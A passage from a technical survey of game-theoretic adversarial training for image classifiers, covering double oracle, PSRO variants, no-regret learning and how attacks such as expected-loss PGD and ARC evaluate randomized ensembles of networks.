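Adversarial training is an alternating method because it keeps one classifier and computes new attacks on it at each step. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023) study it as alternating best responses in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, using a game simple enough to analyse completely. The classifier is linear, so it predicts a class from the sign of a weighted sum of the input features. The payoff is the hinge loss plus a penalty on large weights. The hinge loss is zero for inputs classified correctly by a wide enough margin and grows steadily as the margin shrinks. The features are independent given the class, and each feature's average is μ in one class and −μ in the other. The attacker may shift every feature by up to ε.

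Balcan and colleagues call a feature non-robust if its average is no larger than the attacker's budget ε. Against a linear classifier, the worst attack shifts every feature by ε against the sign of its weight. In their synthetic data, non-robust features have μ = 0.01 and the budget is 0.02. If such a feature has a positive weight, the attacker moves its average in the positive class from 0.01 to −0.01. A classifier trained on the attacked data then learns a negative weight. The attacker now shifts the original feature the other way, from 0.01 to 0.03, and the next classifier gives it a positive weight again.

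They prove that a nonzero weight on a non-robust feature never keeps the same sign from one round to the next. When the data have many non-robust features and the penalty on weights is large enough, the weights do not converge. Yet the game has a pure Nash equilibrium, and the equilibrium classifier is unique and gives non-robust features no weight. The equilibrium attack is milder than the worst-case one and shifts each non-robust feature by exactly its average. The feature then carries no information on average, so the defender has no reason to use it.

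A mixture of full-strength attacks can have the same effect. If the attacker shifts a single non-robust feature with the numbers above down by 0.02 with probability 3/4 and up by 0.02 with probability 1/4, its average in the positive class is ¾ × (−0.01) + ¼ × 0.03 = 0. Balcan and colleagues do not consider this mixture. A defender who trains on both attacks in these proportions gains nothing from the feature, while one who trains only on the latest attack flips the sign of the feature's weight every time.

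Their experiments compare alternating best responses with a method that puts the formula for the worst attack directly into the training loss. The synthetic data have 2,000 weak features and one strong feature that is correct 70% of the time. Alternating training reached 100% accuracy on unaltered data and 0% robust accuracy, while the direct method reached 70% on both. Because the classifier is linear, these robust accuracies are exact and do not depend on the quality of an attack. On distinguishing the digits 0 and 1 with a perturbation budget of 64/255, robust accuracy after ten rounds was about 20% for alternating training and about 80% for the direct method.

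How far this applies to ordinary adversarial training depends on how long the defender trains between attacks. Balcan and colleagues took five gradient steps per round in the digit experiment. With only one step, the two methods had similar robust accuracy. With two steps, alternating training lost about ten percentage points, and with three almost twenty. Danskin's theorem explains the one-step result, since the gradient on the worst altered inputs is also the gradient of the worst-case loss. Mądry and colleagues take one step per batch, so their procedure is close to the one-step case. The warning applies more strongly to a defender who trains to completion on one fixed set of attacked images, as Hamm and Mehra did. A PSRO defender also trains to completion, so it relies on having several attacks in the mix.

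The theorems assume linear classifiers and exact optimization by both players. Balcan and colleagues leave neural networks to future work.

### No-regret learning

Another way to avoid endless cycles is to adjust probabilities gradually. The standard method of this kind is multiplicative weights. It gives every option s a weight, plays each option with a probability proportional to its weight, and after each step updates

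$$w_{t+1}(s)=w_t(s)\,e^{-\eta\,\ell_t(s)}$$

where ℓ is the loss that the option would have had against the opponent's latest mixture and η is the learning rate. Options that keep losing fade away quickly, but an option that starts doing well again can recover.

The guarantee is about regret, the difference between a player's total loss and the total loss of the best single option in hindsight. Wang and colleagues give the bound for losses between −1 and 1: with n options and a well-chosen learning rate, regret after T steps is at most √(2T ln n). If both players learn this way, the exploitability of their average strategies is at most the sum of their average regrets, so

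$$\text{exploitability}\le 2\sqrt{\frac{2\ln n}{T}}$$

Bringing this below 0.1 takes about 5,500 steps when each player has a thousand options and about 11,000 when each has a million. The number of steps therefore grows slowly with the size of the game, but memory use grows much faster, because the method needs a weight for every option and the loss of every option at every step. An attacker who alters images has far too many options for this method.

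The guarantee also covers only the average strategies. The current strategies may keep cycling, as in work that Balcan and colleagues cite. A defender's average strategy is a mixed defense that uses each classifier in proportion to how often the defender played it. The theorem gives no guarantee for a single network whose weights are the average of those classifiers' weights.

| Method | What it stores | Guarantee in a finite zero-sum game |
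|---|---|---|
| Alternating best responses | The newest option of each player | None, may cycle forever |
| Fictitious play | Every past response | Average play approaches equilibrium |
| Double oracle | The options found and their payoff table | Exact equilibrium, but possibly only after listing every option |
| Multiplicative weights | A weight for every option in the game | Exploitability of order √(ln n / T) for average play |
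| Online Double Oracle | A weight for each option found | Exploitability of order √(k ln k / T) for average play |

Online Double Oracle combines the last two ideas by running multiplicative weights on the short lists, whose final length is k.

### Rounds that make the defense worse

PSRO requires a lot of computation, and some of it is wasted because a new round can leave the defender worse off. Researchers tested remedies for this and PSRO's other inefficiencies on card games, grid worlds and random matrices, but not on a classifier under attack.

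In the three-point example, exploitability can rise during a double-oracle run. Suppose the defender's list contains only the classifier that answers "blue" everywhere, and the attacker's list contains only "no change". The defender's worst-case error rate is 1/2. Classifier A errs on a quarter of the unchanged inputs, so double oracle adds it, and the defender always plays A in the equilibrium of the new restricted game. But the attacker can move the blue points left, which makes A get everything wrong. The worst-case error rate has risen from 1/2 to 1, and the exploitability from 1/4 to 3/4. According to *Self-Play PSRO* (2022), exploitability may increase arbitrarily before the run converges, which is a serious problem in games where running to convergence is impractical.

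McAleer, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Anytime PSRO for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, changed the restricted game to fix this. Their method computes the defender's mixture using only the options on his list, but allows the attacker every option in the full game. In the example, the defender would keep playing "blue everywhere", since adding any share of A raises the worst case. Exploitability cannot rise when the list grows, because the old mixture remains available. In tests on Leduc poker and random matrix games, exploitability fell steadily and ended far below that of double oracle and PSRO.

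The drawback is that this mixture can't be computed from the payoff table alone. McAleer and colleagues find it with a no-regret algorithm that keeps adjusting the mixture while the opponent keeps updating a best response to it. If the opponent's best response is trained, the guarantee holds only up to the error in that training. A defender could use the same method by adjusting the probabilities assigned to the classifiers while an attack runs against the current mixture.

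One objection to using this mixture as the training target, relayed by Bighashdel and colleagues, is that the least exploitable mixture on a growing list never gets worse, whatever rule produced the options. One could therefore run ordinary double oracle and compute that mixture only at the end. Returning the mixture from the round with the lowest upper bound, as Adam and colleagues suggest, takes even less computation, and in the example above it would recover the first round's defense.

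### Filling the table and training the networks

Every new option needs a payoff against every option on the other list. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation-Free PSRO*, count the cost as

$$\big(M^N-(M-1)^N\big)\times K$$

practice games per round, for N players with M options each and K games per entry. With four players, ten options each and 1,000 games per entry, the count is 3.4 million, while training one best response usually takes around 10,000. An attacker and a defender are only two players, however. The same formula then gives 19,000 games, or 199,000 once the lists reach 100 options.

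Simulation-free methods skip these separate games and use the results of the practice games from training. They raise the probability of a frozen opponent that has recently done well against the learner. Liu and colleagues also cap the length of the list, and 30 options worked well in their games. When the list is full, they solve the restricted game, set aside the options that the equilibrium uses, and repeat with the rest until none remain. They then drop the least-used option in the last group.

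They measured exploitability on Leduc poker and on a two-player version of Goofspiel, a card game with simultaneous bids. Their method did slightly better than the best earlier method on Leduc and better than all of them on Goofspiel. Standard PSRO took 2.58 times as long as their method on Leduc and 1.81 times as long on Goofspiel. It took 6.23 times as long on three-player Goofspiel, where they ranked the methods by playing them against each other. Much of the speed advantage therefore comes from having more than two players.

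Dropping options is risky because a forgotten opponent may become relevant again. Liu and colleagues found that performance in Leduc got much worse when they removed options at random, and that keeping a very short list also hurt. Another drawback is that the final mixture has to be computed from a rough payoff table, whose entries come from games played while the learner was still improving. Aung and colleagues pruned their image generators more simply, deleting the options with the lowest equilibrium probability once a list got too long. Their networks scored better on image quality than ordinarily trained ones, but generating images is a different problem from withstanding attacks.

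Training also takes a lot of compute, since a network that starts from scratch in each round has to relearn the basics. Lanctot and colleagues fix the number of rounds in advance and train all the networks in parallel, each against slightly outdated copies of the networks for earlier rounds. Other variants start each new network from an earlier one, or store all policies in one shared network. These shortcuts save time, but they also change what the oracle returns. If a new network starts close to an old one and trains only briefly, it may end up nearly identical to it and add little to the population.

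Diversity bonuses work against such near-copies. They add a term to the training objective:

$$\max_{\beta}\; u(\beta,\sigma)+\lambda\,D(\beta)$$

Here u is the payoff of the new policy β against the opponent's mixture σ, D measures how much β differs from the player's existing policies, and λ sets the size of the bonus. D can compare either payoffs or behaviour. Liu and colleagues argue that covering a wider range of payoffs does not necessarily bring the players closer to equilibrium, and they prefer measures of behaviour that enlarge the set of strategies the player can form by mixing. A behavioural bonus helped their method on Leduc but not on Goofspiel, and the reverse was true of the anytime rule for weighting opponents. They suspect that features of the individual games explain the difference, but offer no rule for predicting which technique will help in a given game.

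### New options and noisy responses

Virtual Double Oracle, a variant by Wang and colleagues, speeds up another part of the loop by giving each new option the weight it would have earned had it been available from the start. Suppose two old options have weights 2 and 1 and a new one would have earned 3. The method plays them with probabilities 1/3, 1/6 and 1/2. Online Double Oracle would restart at 1/3 each, discarding the information that the first option had been doing better than the second.

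Wang and colleagues prove a rate of √(k/T) for their method, which removes the logarithm from the rate of Online Double Oracle. The proof requires that the total penalty for adding options grow at most in proportion to k. An option that takes half of the play on arrival adds ln 2, or 0.69, to this total, and one that takes 99% adds 4.6. They checked this condition empirically but did not prove that it always holds. The rate also covers only switches to options that the run has found. For a classifier, the remaining exploitability would include every attack that the attacker's oracle had failed to return.

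They tested the method on random matrix games with up to 100 by 100 actions and on small card games, including Kuhn poker, Leduc poker and four-card Goofspiel. On Kuhn poker with exact best responses, it found a set of strategies containing an approximate equilibrium after about 20 oracle calls, versus about 55 for Online Double Oracle. The discounted version's lead over Online Double Oracle is harder to judge because they chose the discount after seeing the results.

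Wang and colleagues also tested imperfect oracles, the only kind available for neural networks. One oracle found the exact best response and then replaced 10% of its decisions, on average, with random moves. Another found the exact best response to a sample of ten opponents instead of the full mixture. In both cases the undiscounted method had higher exploitability than Online Double Oracle on Leduc and Goofspiel. Wang and colleagues think the undiscounted method relies too heavily on early, noisy responses, and recommend a stronger discount when oracles are approximate.

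## Attack algorithms and training runs as approximate best responses

For neural classifiers, PGD approximates the attacker's exact oracle, and training approximates the defender's. Even an exact best response is best only among the options the game allows, so the first step is to define each player's options.

### What counts as a strategy

*Randomization matters* (Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2020) defines the attacker's strategy as a function that takes an image and its true label and returns one altered copy within the budget. Meunier and colleagues also let the attacker draw the copy at random for each image. Against a fixed defense, randomizing does not help the attacker, because some single copy does at least as well as any random choice among copies. It helps only an attacker who has to commit first, as in the restricted game.

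Researchers often give the attacker fewer options than this:

| Attacker's strategy | What he chooses | What he cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| An altered copy of each image | 3,072 colour values per image | Nothing that the budget allows is missing |
| One change for all images | 3,072 colour values in total | Fit the change to the image |
| A trained attack generator | The weights of a network that produces changes | Make changes that the network cannot produce |
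| A named attack algorithm | An entry on a short list | Find errors that the listed algorithms miss |

Taking options away from the attacker can lower the value of the game but cannot raise it. In the three-point example, suppose the attacker has to move all points by the same amount. (This variant is a new calculation.) If he moves everything left by 1, classifier A's error rate is 3/4 and classifier B's is 1/2. If he moves everything right by 1, the rates are reversed. The best defense is still an even mixture of A and B, but the value is now 5/8 instead of 3/4. A researcher who solved this game would report an error rate of 62.5% for a defense that fails 75% of the time when the attacker can move each point separately.

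*Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022) uses the shortest lists of attacks and defenses. It takes a set of state-of-the-art methods as the players' only options and solves the resulting payoff table with a linear program. The solution is exact for that table but does not account for attacks outside it.

Naming an attack algorithm also doesn't specify which classifier it attacks. If a researcher fills in each table entry by running PGD against the classifier in that row, the attacker in effect moves after the defender's draw, but against a mixed defense the attacker should move before it. To keep the correct order, the researcher has to store the altered images or run the algorithm against the whole mixture.

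The defender's options can be all weight settings of one architecture, several architectures with their weights, or a fixed list of trained networks. Leaving out a good classifier raises the value of the game, as the missing "blue everywhere" classifier did in the three-point example. Restricting the attacker lowers the value, so a game that restricts both players may have a value above or below that of the full game.

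### Attacking a mixture through its average loss

To attack a mixture, the attacker has to find one altered copy that fools as much of it as possible. The usual method is PGD on the mixture's expected loss:

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\Big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\Big(\nabla_x \sum_{i} p_i\,L(\theta_i,x^{t},y)\Big)\Big)$$

Here p_i is the probability that the defender draws network i. The white-box attacker knows these probabilities, so he can compute the average exactly.

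Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, showed that this attack has a basic flaw. They analyse classifiers that answer +1 or −1 according to the sign of a score w_i·x + b_i. For an input with true label y, the gradient of the expected cross-entropy is

$$g=-y\sum_i p_i\,\lambda_i\,w_i$$

where λ_i is the probability that classifier i gives to the wrong label. A single linear classifier with the weights Σ p_i λ_i w_i would produce a gradient in the same direction, and PGD uses only the direction. Each step of the attack on the mixture is therefore a step against this auxiliary classifier, which may not be in the mixture at all.

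They call an attack consistent if it finds an error whenever every member classifies the original input correctly and some permitted change would fool at least one of them. Their proof that expected-loss PGD is not consistent uses two linear classifiers with opposite weights. In one dimension, their scores could be x + 1 and 1 − x. Both correctly answer +1 at x = 0. With a budget of 2, the attacker can move the input to x = 2, where the second classifier is wrong and an even mixture fails half the time. But the two gradients cancel at x = 0, so the attack never moves the input.

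That failure depends on the starting point, since a small random step to either side would break the tie. In the following two-dimensional example, constructed for this report, the attack fails from every starting point. The two scores are 0.8 + x₁ and 0.8 + x₂, both classifiers are correct at the origin, and the attacker can move the input by a Euclidean distance of at most 1. Decreasing either coordinate by 1 makes one score negative, so an even mixture can be made to fail half the time. But the expected cross-entropy is highest at the diagonal point (−0.71, −0.71), where both scores are still 0.09 and both classifiers are correct. The gradient leads the attack to that point, so it finds no error and the mixture appears safe.

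Searching harder for the highest expected loss does not fix this. Dbouk and Shanbhag attacked a mixture of two ResNet-20 networks, which are small image models. The mixture's robust accuracy was 61.10% under expected-loss PGD and 62.95% under a version with ten random restarts, which was meant to be a stronger attack.

Their remedy, called ARC (Attacking Randomized ensembles of Classifiers), goes through the members one at a time, starting with the most probable:

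1. For each member, it computes the direction of the shortest route across that member's decision boundary.
2. It adds enough of this direction to the current change to fool the member, if the budget permits, and rescales the result to the budget.
3. It keeps the new change only if the mixture's expected accuracy, counted in right and wrong answers, does not go up.

For linear classifiers with two classes, one pass of ARC is provably consistent. In the example above, ARC fools one of the two classifiers, which is the best any attacker can do. For neural networks, ARC replaces each network by its linear approximation near the current point and repeats the pass many times, and the proof no longer applies. Even in the linear case, consistency guarantees only that ARC finds some error, and it may miss the change that fools the largest share of the mixture.

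### The case of boosted adversarial training

Pinot and colleagues built a mixture of two networks using a method they call boosted adversarial training. They adversarially trained the first network, stored the images produced by PGD attacks on it, and then trained the second network on those images in the ordinary way. They proved that, if the attacker incurs a small penalty for altering images, then for any single classifier, some mixture of this kind does better.

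On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, Pinot and colleagues' mixture reached 55% robust accuracy under expected-loss PGD, compared with 42% for a single adversarially trained network. On CIFAR-100, the mixture reached 40% and the single network 26%. The evaluation was careful by the standards of the time, using the exact average over the two networks and five times as many attack steps as in training. They cautioned that their method came with no guarantee of certified accuracy and that better attacks always turn up.

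Dbouk and Shanbhag rebuilt the defense with five architectures on CIFAR-10. They chose the probabilities that looked best under expected-loss PGD, which consistently put about 0.9 on the first network. The robust accuracies at 8/255 were:

| Architecture | Single network, PGD | Mixture, expected-loss PGD | Mixture, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 45.66% | 61.10% | 40.71% |
| MobileNetV1 | 49.23% | 59.27% | 44.59% |
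| VGG-16 | 49.02% | 57.82% | 42.93% |
| ResNet-18 | 51.73% | 61.61% | 47.43% |
| WideResNet-28-4 | 51.88% | 63.86% | 48.65% |

Under the old attack, the mixture seemed to gain 15 points with ResNet-20 and 9 to 12 points with the other architectures. Under ARC, it scored 3 to 6 points below the single network in every row.

That deficit somewhat overstates the mixture's disadvantage, because the single networks faced only PGD. When Dbouk and Shanbhag also ran ARC on the single ResNet-20, its robust accuracy fell to 42.36%, leaving a gap of 1.7 points. The corresponding gaps were 0.9 points on CIFAR-100 and 1.5 points on ImageNet, where the budget was 4/255. The apparent gain from mixing still disappeared. When they varied the probabilities under ARC, the best choice was always to play the first network alone.

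A simple count would have exposed the problem without any new attack. The second ResNet-20 has a robust accuracy of 0%, since PGD fools it on every test image. PGD fools the first on 54.34% of them. An attacker can use the attack on the first network wherever it works and the attack on the second everywhere else. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, this causes errors at a rate of at least

$$0.9\times 54.34\%+0.1\times 45.66\%\approx 53.5\%$$

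The mixture's robust accuracy therefore cannot exceed 46.5%, far below the 61.10% that expected-loss PGD suggested.

The same count shows that ARC also misses errors. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the mixture's robust accuracy under ARC was 52.01%, compared with 49.01% for the first network alone and 0% for the second. *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2023) proves a general lower bound on a mixture's adversarial risk. For these two networks, the bound implies that no choice of probabilities can give a robust accuracy above 50%. ARC's figure is therefore at least two points too high, and probably nearer three given the mixture's probability of 0.9 on the first network.

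Cross-entropy probably made the old attack worse on these mixtures because it has no upper limit. Suppose, for illustration, that fooling the first network raises its loss from 0.5 to 1.5, while fooling the fragile second network raises its loss from 0 to 20. If the networks have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, fooling the first raises the average loss by 0.9 and fooling the second raises it by 2. The gradient then pushes the attack towards the second network, even though that network is used only a tenth of the time. This explanation fits one of Dbouk and Shanbhag's experiments, in which attacking the first network alone did more damage than expected-loss PGD when that network had a probability of 0.8 or more.

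The flaw also appears outside boosted adversarial training. DVERGE trains several networks to resist each other's adversarial examples. Dbouk and Shanbhag took three such ResNet-20 networks, each of which correctly classified about 87% of the images that fooled the others, though none withstood attacks aimed at itself. An even mixture of the three had a robust accuracy of 43.36% under expected-loss PGD and 14.88% under ARC. The two attacks gave similar results for mixtures of networks that were adversarially trained separately. Expected-loss PGD thus overestimates robustness most when the members are fragile in different ways, and a defender gets such members by training each new network against old attacks.

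### Exact oracles and the hardness of the attacker's problem

*Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers* (Perdomo and Singer, 2019) compares approximate attack oracles with an exact one. In its game, the defender has a fixed list of n classifiers and the attacker alters a single image within a Euclidean budget. The method updates the classifiers' probabilities with multiplicative weights, and in each round the attacker's oracle returns a best response to the current probabilities. Classifiers that the latest change did not fool gain probability, so the next best response concentrates on them. The attacker's final strategy, an even mixture of all the changes found, approaches equilibrium as the rounds continue, provided that every best response is exact.

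Their exact oracle works for linear classifiers. With k classes and n classifiers, there are kⁿ combinations of predicted labels, each corresponding to a flat-sided region of the input space. For each region, a standard optimization program finds the point closest to the image. Among the points within the perturbation budget, the oracle picks the one that fools the set of classifiers with the highest total probability. Five classifiers give 243 regions with three classes and 100,000 with ten.

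This enumeration is manageable for a short list but grows exponentially with n. Perdomo and Singer prove that the attacker's problem is NP-hard when the number of classifiers grows with the size of the input, even for linear classifiers with two classes, so no known method solves every case in reasonable time. The attacker must choose which classifiers to fool, because the budget may cover many different subsets but not all the classifiers at once. With neural networks, even a single region is hard to search because its boundaries are curved and irregular. Meunier and colleagues also note that the attacker's maximization is usually NP-hard. They assume an oracle that comes close to the maximum, and their convergence guarantee includes the oracle's error.

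Hardness is a worst-case property, so a particular mixture may be easy to attack. But double oracle adds up to one classifier per round, and each addition can double the number of subsets the attacker may have to consider.

For longer lists, Perdomo and Singer run PGD on a loss that measures how far a classifier is from making an error. The loss is zero once the classifier is wrong, so unlike cross-entropy, it doesn't reward fooling a classifier more thoroughly. For linear classifiers with two classes, they prove that PGD on this loss finds the best response whenever some permitted change fools the entire list. Otherwise there is no guarantee. In the two-dimensional example above, no change fools both classifiers, and PGD again reaches the useless diagonal point.

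They tested both oracles on two sets of five classifiers. The first set consisted of linear classifiers for the MNIST digits 0, 1 and 2, each trained on a different random quarter of the pixels so that they would have different weaknesses. The second consisted of published ImageNet networks with five different architectures. For each of 100 images that all five got right, they measured the accuracy of whichever classifier did best against the attack, then averaged over the images:

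| Attack | MNIST, linear | ImageNet, networks |
|---|---|---|
| Best attack on one member | 100% | 99% |
| Attack on the averaged ensemble | 55% | 55% |
| One best response to an even mixture | 30% | 36% |
| Multiplicative weights, PGD oracle | 52% | 24.2% |
| Multiplicative weights, exact oracle | 16.8% | none exists |

The single best response comes from the exact oracle on MNIST and from PGD on ImageNet. The measure favours the defender because it in effect lets them pick a different classifier for each image, whereas a real defender has to choose among classifiers with the same probabilities for every image.

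On MNIST, the last two rows describe the same game and algorithm with different oracles. With the PGD oracle, the defender appears able to keep an accuracy of about 52%, but the exact oracle shows that it can keep at most 16.8%. Many rounds of PGD even produced a weaker attack than a single exact best response. These conditions are close to the worst for PGD because the classifiers were built to have different weaknesses. On ImageNet, repeating the rounds lowered the accuracy from 36% to 24.2%, but nobody knows how much further an exact oracle would have lowered it.

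### Training against stored attacks

To approximate the defender's best response to an attack mixture q, a training run minimizes the average cross-entropy

$$\min_{\theta}\;\sum_j q_j\,\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}L\big(\theta,a_j(x_i),y_i\big)$$

where a_j(x_i) is the copy of image i stored for attack j. For each image in a batch, the trainer can draw an attack with probability q_j and use the stored copy. Adversarial training, by contrast, recomputes the attack at every step, so the altered images keep up with the changing weights.

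A classifier can make no errors on the stored attacks and still fail on unaltered inputs. In the three-point example, the classifier that labels points near 0 red and all others blue makes no errors against an equal mixture of "left" and "right", but it gets every unaltered point wrong because it has learned to recognize the attack. Double oracle corrects this by adding "no change" to the attacker's list, which takes another round.

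The same thing happens in real networks with boosted adversarial training, where the second network is a defender's response to one stored attack. Dbouk and Shanbhag found that the second network was very successful against the first network's adversarial examples. Its accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images was 77.64%, slightly above the first network's 75.96%. Yet its robust accuracy was 0%, because nothing in its training penalized new weaknesses.

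Stored copies can also cause overfitting, because each attack supplies one fixed copy per training image and a large network can memorize those copies without learning anything that carries over to test images. Adversarial training overfits even though it generates fresh attacks, so researchers usually stop it early. Meunier and colleagues kept the version of their mixture that did best under PGD on the test images. This avoids overfitting but makes the reported result slightly optimistic, because they used the test images to choose the network.

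A network initialized from earlier weights can also lose its resistance to an old attack once the restricted game assigns that attack zero probability. As in PSRO, the defender can prevent this by keeping a minimum probability on every stored attack.

In their 2023 paper, Dbouk and Shanbhag propose another solution, BARRE. It starts each new network from the previous one's weights and trains it on attacks against the whole mixture, including the network in training. The attack therefore adapts whenever the new network develops a weakness. This is no longer a best response to a fixed opponent, so the convergence argument for double oracle does not cover it. The robust accuracies under ARC on CIFAR-10 were:

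| Architecture | One network | Several, trained separately | BARRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 (five networks) | 41.99% | 45.77% | 47.35% |
| MobileNetV1 (five networks) | 46.22% | 49.57% | 49.91% |
| ResNet-18 (four networks) | 48.72% | 51.43% | 52.13% |

The middle column shows a mixture of networks, each given ordinary adversarial training from a different random start. This mixture provides most of the gain. BARRE adds another 0.3 to 1.6 points, bringing the total improvement over one network to 3 to 5 points, about a third of what boosted adversarial training had seemed to offer.

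A training run does not prove that it found the best weights. If a new network errs on 30% of the images in the attack mixture, a different architecture or a longer run might lower that to 20%, but the result does not show whether either would.

### Which errors flatter the defense

Let â be the attack that the attacker's oracle returns against the mixture p, and let f̂ be the network that training returns against the attack mixture q. Both oracles can only fall short of the best option:

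$$R(p,\hat a)\le\max_a R(p,a),\qquad R(\hat f,q)\ge\min_f R(f,q)$$

A weak attacker oracle understates the error rate, so the defense looks better than it is. With a weak defender oracle, the run ends with a poorer mixture than it could have found, and a researcher may conclude that the threat model is harder to defend against than it is. The measured error rate of that mixture is still accurate if the attack on it is strong.

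An attack or training run that falls short of a best response shrinks the measured exploitability, R(p, â) − R(f̂, q). If PGD causes errors on 50% of the images and the newly trained network errs on 48%, the gap appears to be two percentage points. It would be 22 points if a better attack raised the first figure to 60% and a better training run lowered the second to 38%.

The attacker's shortfall is also the more dangerous because the defender's search can exploit it. A procedure that keeps the defenses scoring best under a weak attack favours those on which the attack fails, whether or not they are robust. For example, the grid search for the probabilities in boosted adversarial training chose 0.9 under expected-loss PGD, although 1 was better under ARC. Dbouk and Shanbhag point out that training methods that push the members' gradients apart can have the same effect, because opposing gradients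 cancel in the expected loss. BARRE trains against a version of expected-loss PGD, which they found generalized better than ARC in training. They therefore evaluated the finished mixtures with ARC, which training had not used.

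## Experiments on neural classifiers and what they cost

Few researchers have run anything close to double oracle on a neural image classifier. One experiment runs the full double-oracle loop with trained networks, another trains a mixture with a fixed number of members, and a third solves the game defined by a table of existing defenses and attacks. All three report gains over a single network, but the size of each gain depends on how strongly the researchers attacked the resulting defense.

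### Double oracle with architecture search

Aung, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Double Oracle Neural Architecture Search for Game Theoretic Deep Learning Models*, carried their double-oracle method for image generators over to classifiers, under the name DONAS-AT. The defender's oracle is a neural architecture search, which adjusts a network's layout (the operations that connect its layers) along with its weights. They took the search from AdvRush, an earlier method that looks for robust layouts. A run works as follows:

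1. AdvRush supplies the first classifier, and the attacker's list starts with "no change".
2. The attacker's oracle draws a classifier from the current mixture, computes the gradient of its loss, and shifts every colour value by the whole budget in the direction that raises the loss. It repeats this several times on each batch of images.
3. The defender's oracle searches for a new layout and trains the resulting network on attacks drawn from the attacker's mixture.
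4. The new attack and the new network enter the payoff table, whose entries are cross-entropy losses, and a linear program computes both players' probabilities.

The attacker's oracle is crude because each step is as large as the budget, so a colour value that starts at zero change can only end up unchanged or at one of the two extremes. Aung and colleagues adapted this scheme from "free" adversarial training, which saves time by reusing the gradients that train the network. The scheme suits fast training, but such a weak attack may end the run too early.

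They tested the result with FGSM and with PGD of 20 and 100 steps. Robust accuracy was:

| | FGSM | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 49.81% | 45.86% | 45.10% |
| CIFAR-10, AdvRush | 60.87% | 53.07% | 52.80% |
| CIFAR-10, DONAS-AT | 62.31% | 59.57% | 57.20% |
| SVHN, AdvRush | 94.95% | 91.14% | 90.48% |
| SVHN, DONAS-AT | 95.91% | 91.40% | 91.83% |
| Tiny ImageNet, AdvRush | 25.20% | 23.58% | 22.93% |
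| Tiny ImageNet, DONAS-AT | 28.11% | 26.30% | 24.10% |

DONAS-AT is ahead in every comparison, but on CIFAR-10 its lead over AdvRush shrinks from 6.5 points to 4.4 when the attack runs for 100 steps instead of 20, because DONAS-AT loses 2.4 points and AdvRush only 0.3. The 20-step attack had evidently not converged on DONAS-AT, and the 100-step attack may not have either. On Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, the lead falls from 2.7 points to 1.2.

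Robust accuracy on SVHN rises from 91.40% to 91.83% when the attack goes from 20 steps to 100, which casts some doubt on the evaluation. A 100-step attack that keeps the strongest adversarial example it has found should do at least as well as a 20-step attack with the same starting point and step size. The rise is small and might come from different random starting points, but it could also mean that the gradients give PGD little useful direction. Aung and colleagues did not run AutoAttack, which would help separate these explanations.

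It is also unclear whether the attack targeted a single network or the mixture, because the paper describes the target only as "the model". If it was a single network, the figures are evidence about architecture search and training, not about the value of randomizing. If it was the mixture, the figures may be too high, because the natural version of PGD follows the expected loss, and that attack overstated the robustness of boosted adversarial training by up to 20 points. The paper also omits the classifiers' accuracy on unaltered images and their training time, so the gain can't be weighed against any lost accuracy or added computation.

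The experiment also does not separate the effect of the double-oracle loop from the effect of the extra training. Aung and colleagues did make that comparison for image generators, scoring the generated images by their distance from real ones in a network's feature space, where lower is better. On CIFAR-10, the base method scored 10.87, five generators trained one after another with equilibrium weights scored 9.06, and the full double-oracle loop scored 8.93. The loop therefore accounts for 0.13 of the 1.94 improvement. On Tiny ImageNet, it accounts for 1.18 of 3.92. A similar breakdown for classifiers would show how much of the lead over AdvRush comes from solving a game.

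### What pruning can throw away

When a list gets too long, DONAS-AT deletes the option with the lowest equilibrium probability, a rule it takes from the earlier generator work. In that work, Aung and colleagues tried limits of 5, 10 and 15 options per list. Training did not converge with 5 and took a long time with 15, so they used 10.

The abstract describes this as pruning weakly dominated strategies, meaning options that are never better than some other option and sometimes worse. But a strategy played with low probability is not necessarily weakly dominated, and even weak domination in the restricted game does not make an option safe to delete, as the three-point example shows. In round 3, the defender has classifiers A and B, the attacker has "no change" and "left", and the defender always plays B. A is weakly dominated in this small table because it does as well as B on unchanged inputs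 and worse on "left".

If each player may keep only one option, the defender deletes A, the attacker finds "right", and the players repeat the endless cycle of alternating best responses. With a limit of two, both classifiers stay on the list and the run reaches the equilibrium. The limit therefore has to be at least as large as the number of options that some equilibrium uses, which nobody knows in advance for a neural network.

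The pseudocode also wrongly deletes every option tied for the lowest probability, which would empty the list if the equilibrium gave every option the same probability. Exact ties are unlikely among trained networks but common in small hand-made games.

Aung and colleagues also replaced the list with a single network per player that learns continually, plus a copy of its previous state, so storage stays constant however long the run lasts. A penalty discourages changes to weights that mattered for the earlier version. Images from the best CIFAR-10 model trained this way scored 16.07, about as good as the 16.56 for the pruned version. Whether a classifier could retain its resistance to old attacks in this way is untested.

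### A mixture with a fixed number of networks

In their CIFAR-10 experiment, Meunier and colleagues fix the number of networks at the start, train them all together, and learn the probability of each. Unlike double oracle, which aims at the same equilibrium, this method does not add best responses to a list, and it keeps changing every network until training ends.

For most batches, the trainer picks one network at random, attacks the images with ten-step PGD on the expected loss of the whole mixture, and updates only that network. At intervals, the trainer holds the networks fixed and adjusts their probabilities in the mixture. With a single network, this is ordinary adversarial training.

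The theory behind the method covers only the adjustment of probabilities. With L fixed classifiers, a loss of at most M, and an attack oracle with error δ, the best mixture found in T steps has an adversarial risk that exceeds the optimum by at most

$$2\delta+\frac{2M\sqrt{L}}{\sqrt{T}}$$

With four classifiers, a loss between 0 and 1 and a perfect attack, bringing this excess below one percentage point takes 160,000 steps, each requiring an attack on the whole dataset. Since the bound assumes fixed classifiers, it does not apply to networks that are still training.

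A small synthetic test by Meunier and colleagues follows the theory more closely. They generated ten linear classifiers for points in a plane, with the two classes clustered around centres 3 units apart. The attacker tried 1,000 random moves for each point and kept the most damaging one. Once the attack budget exceeded 2, enough to move a point most of the way between the centres, the best mixture of classifiers had a strictly lower adversarial risk than the best single classifier.

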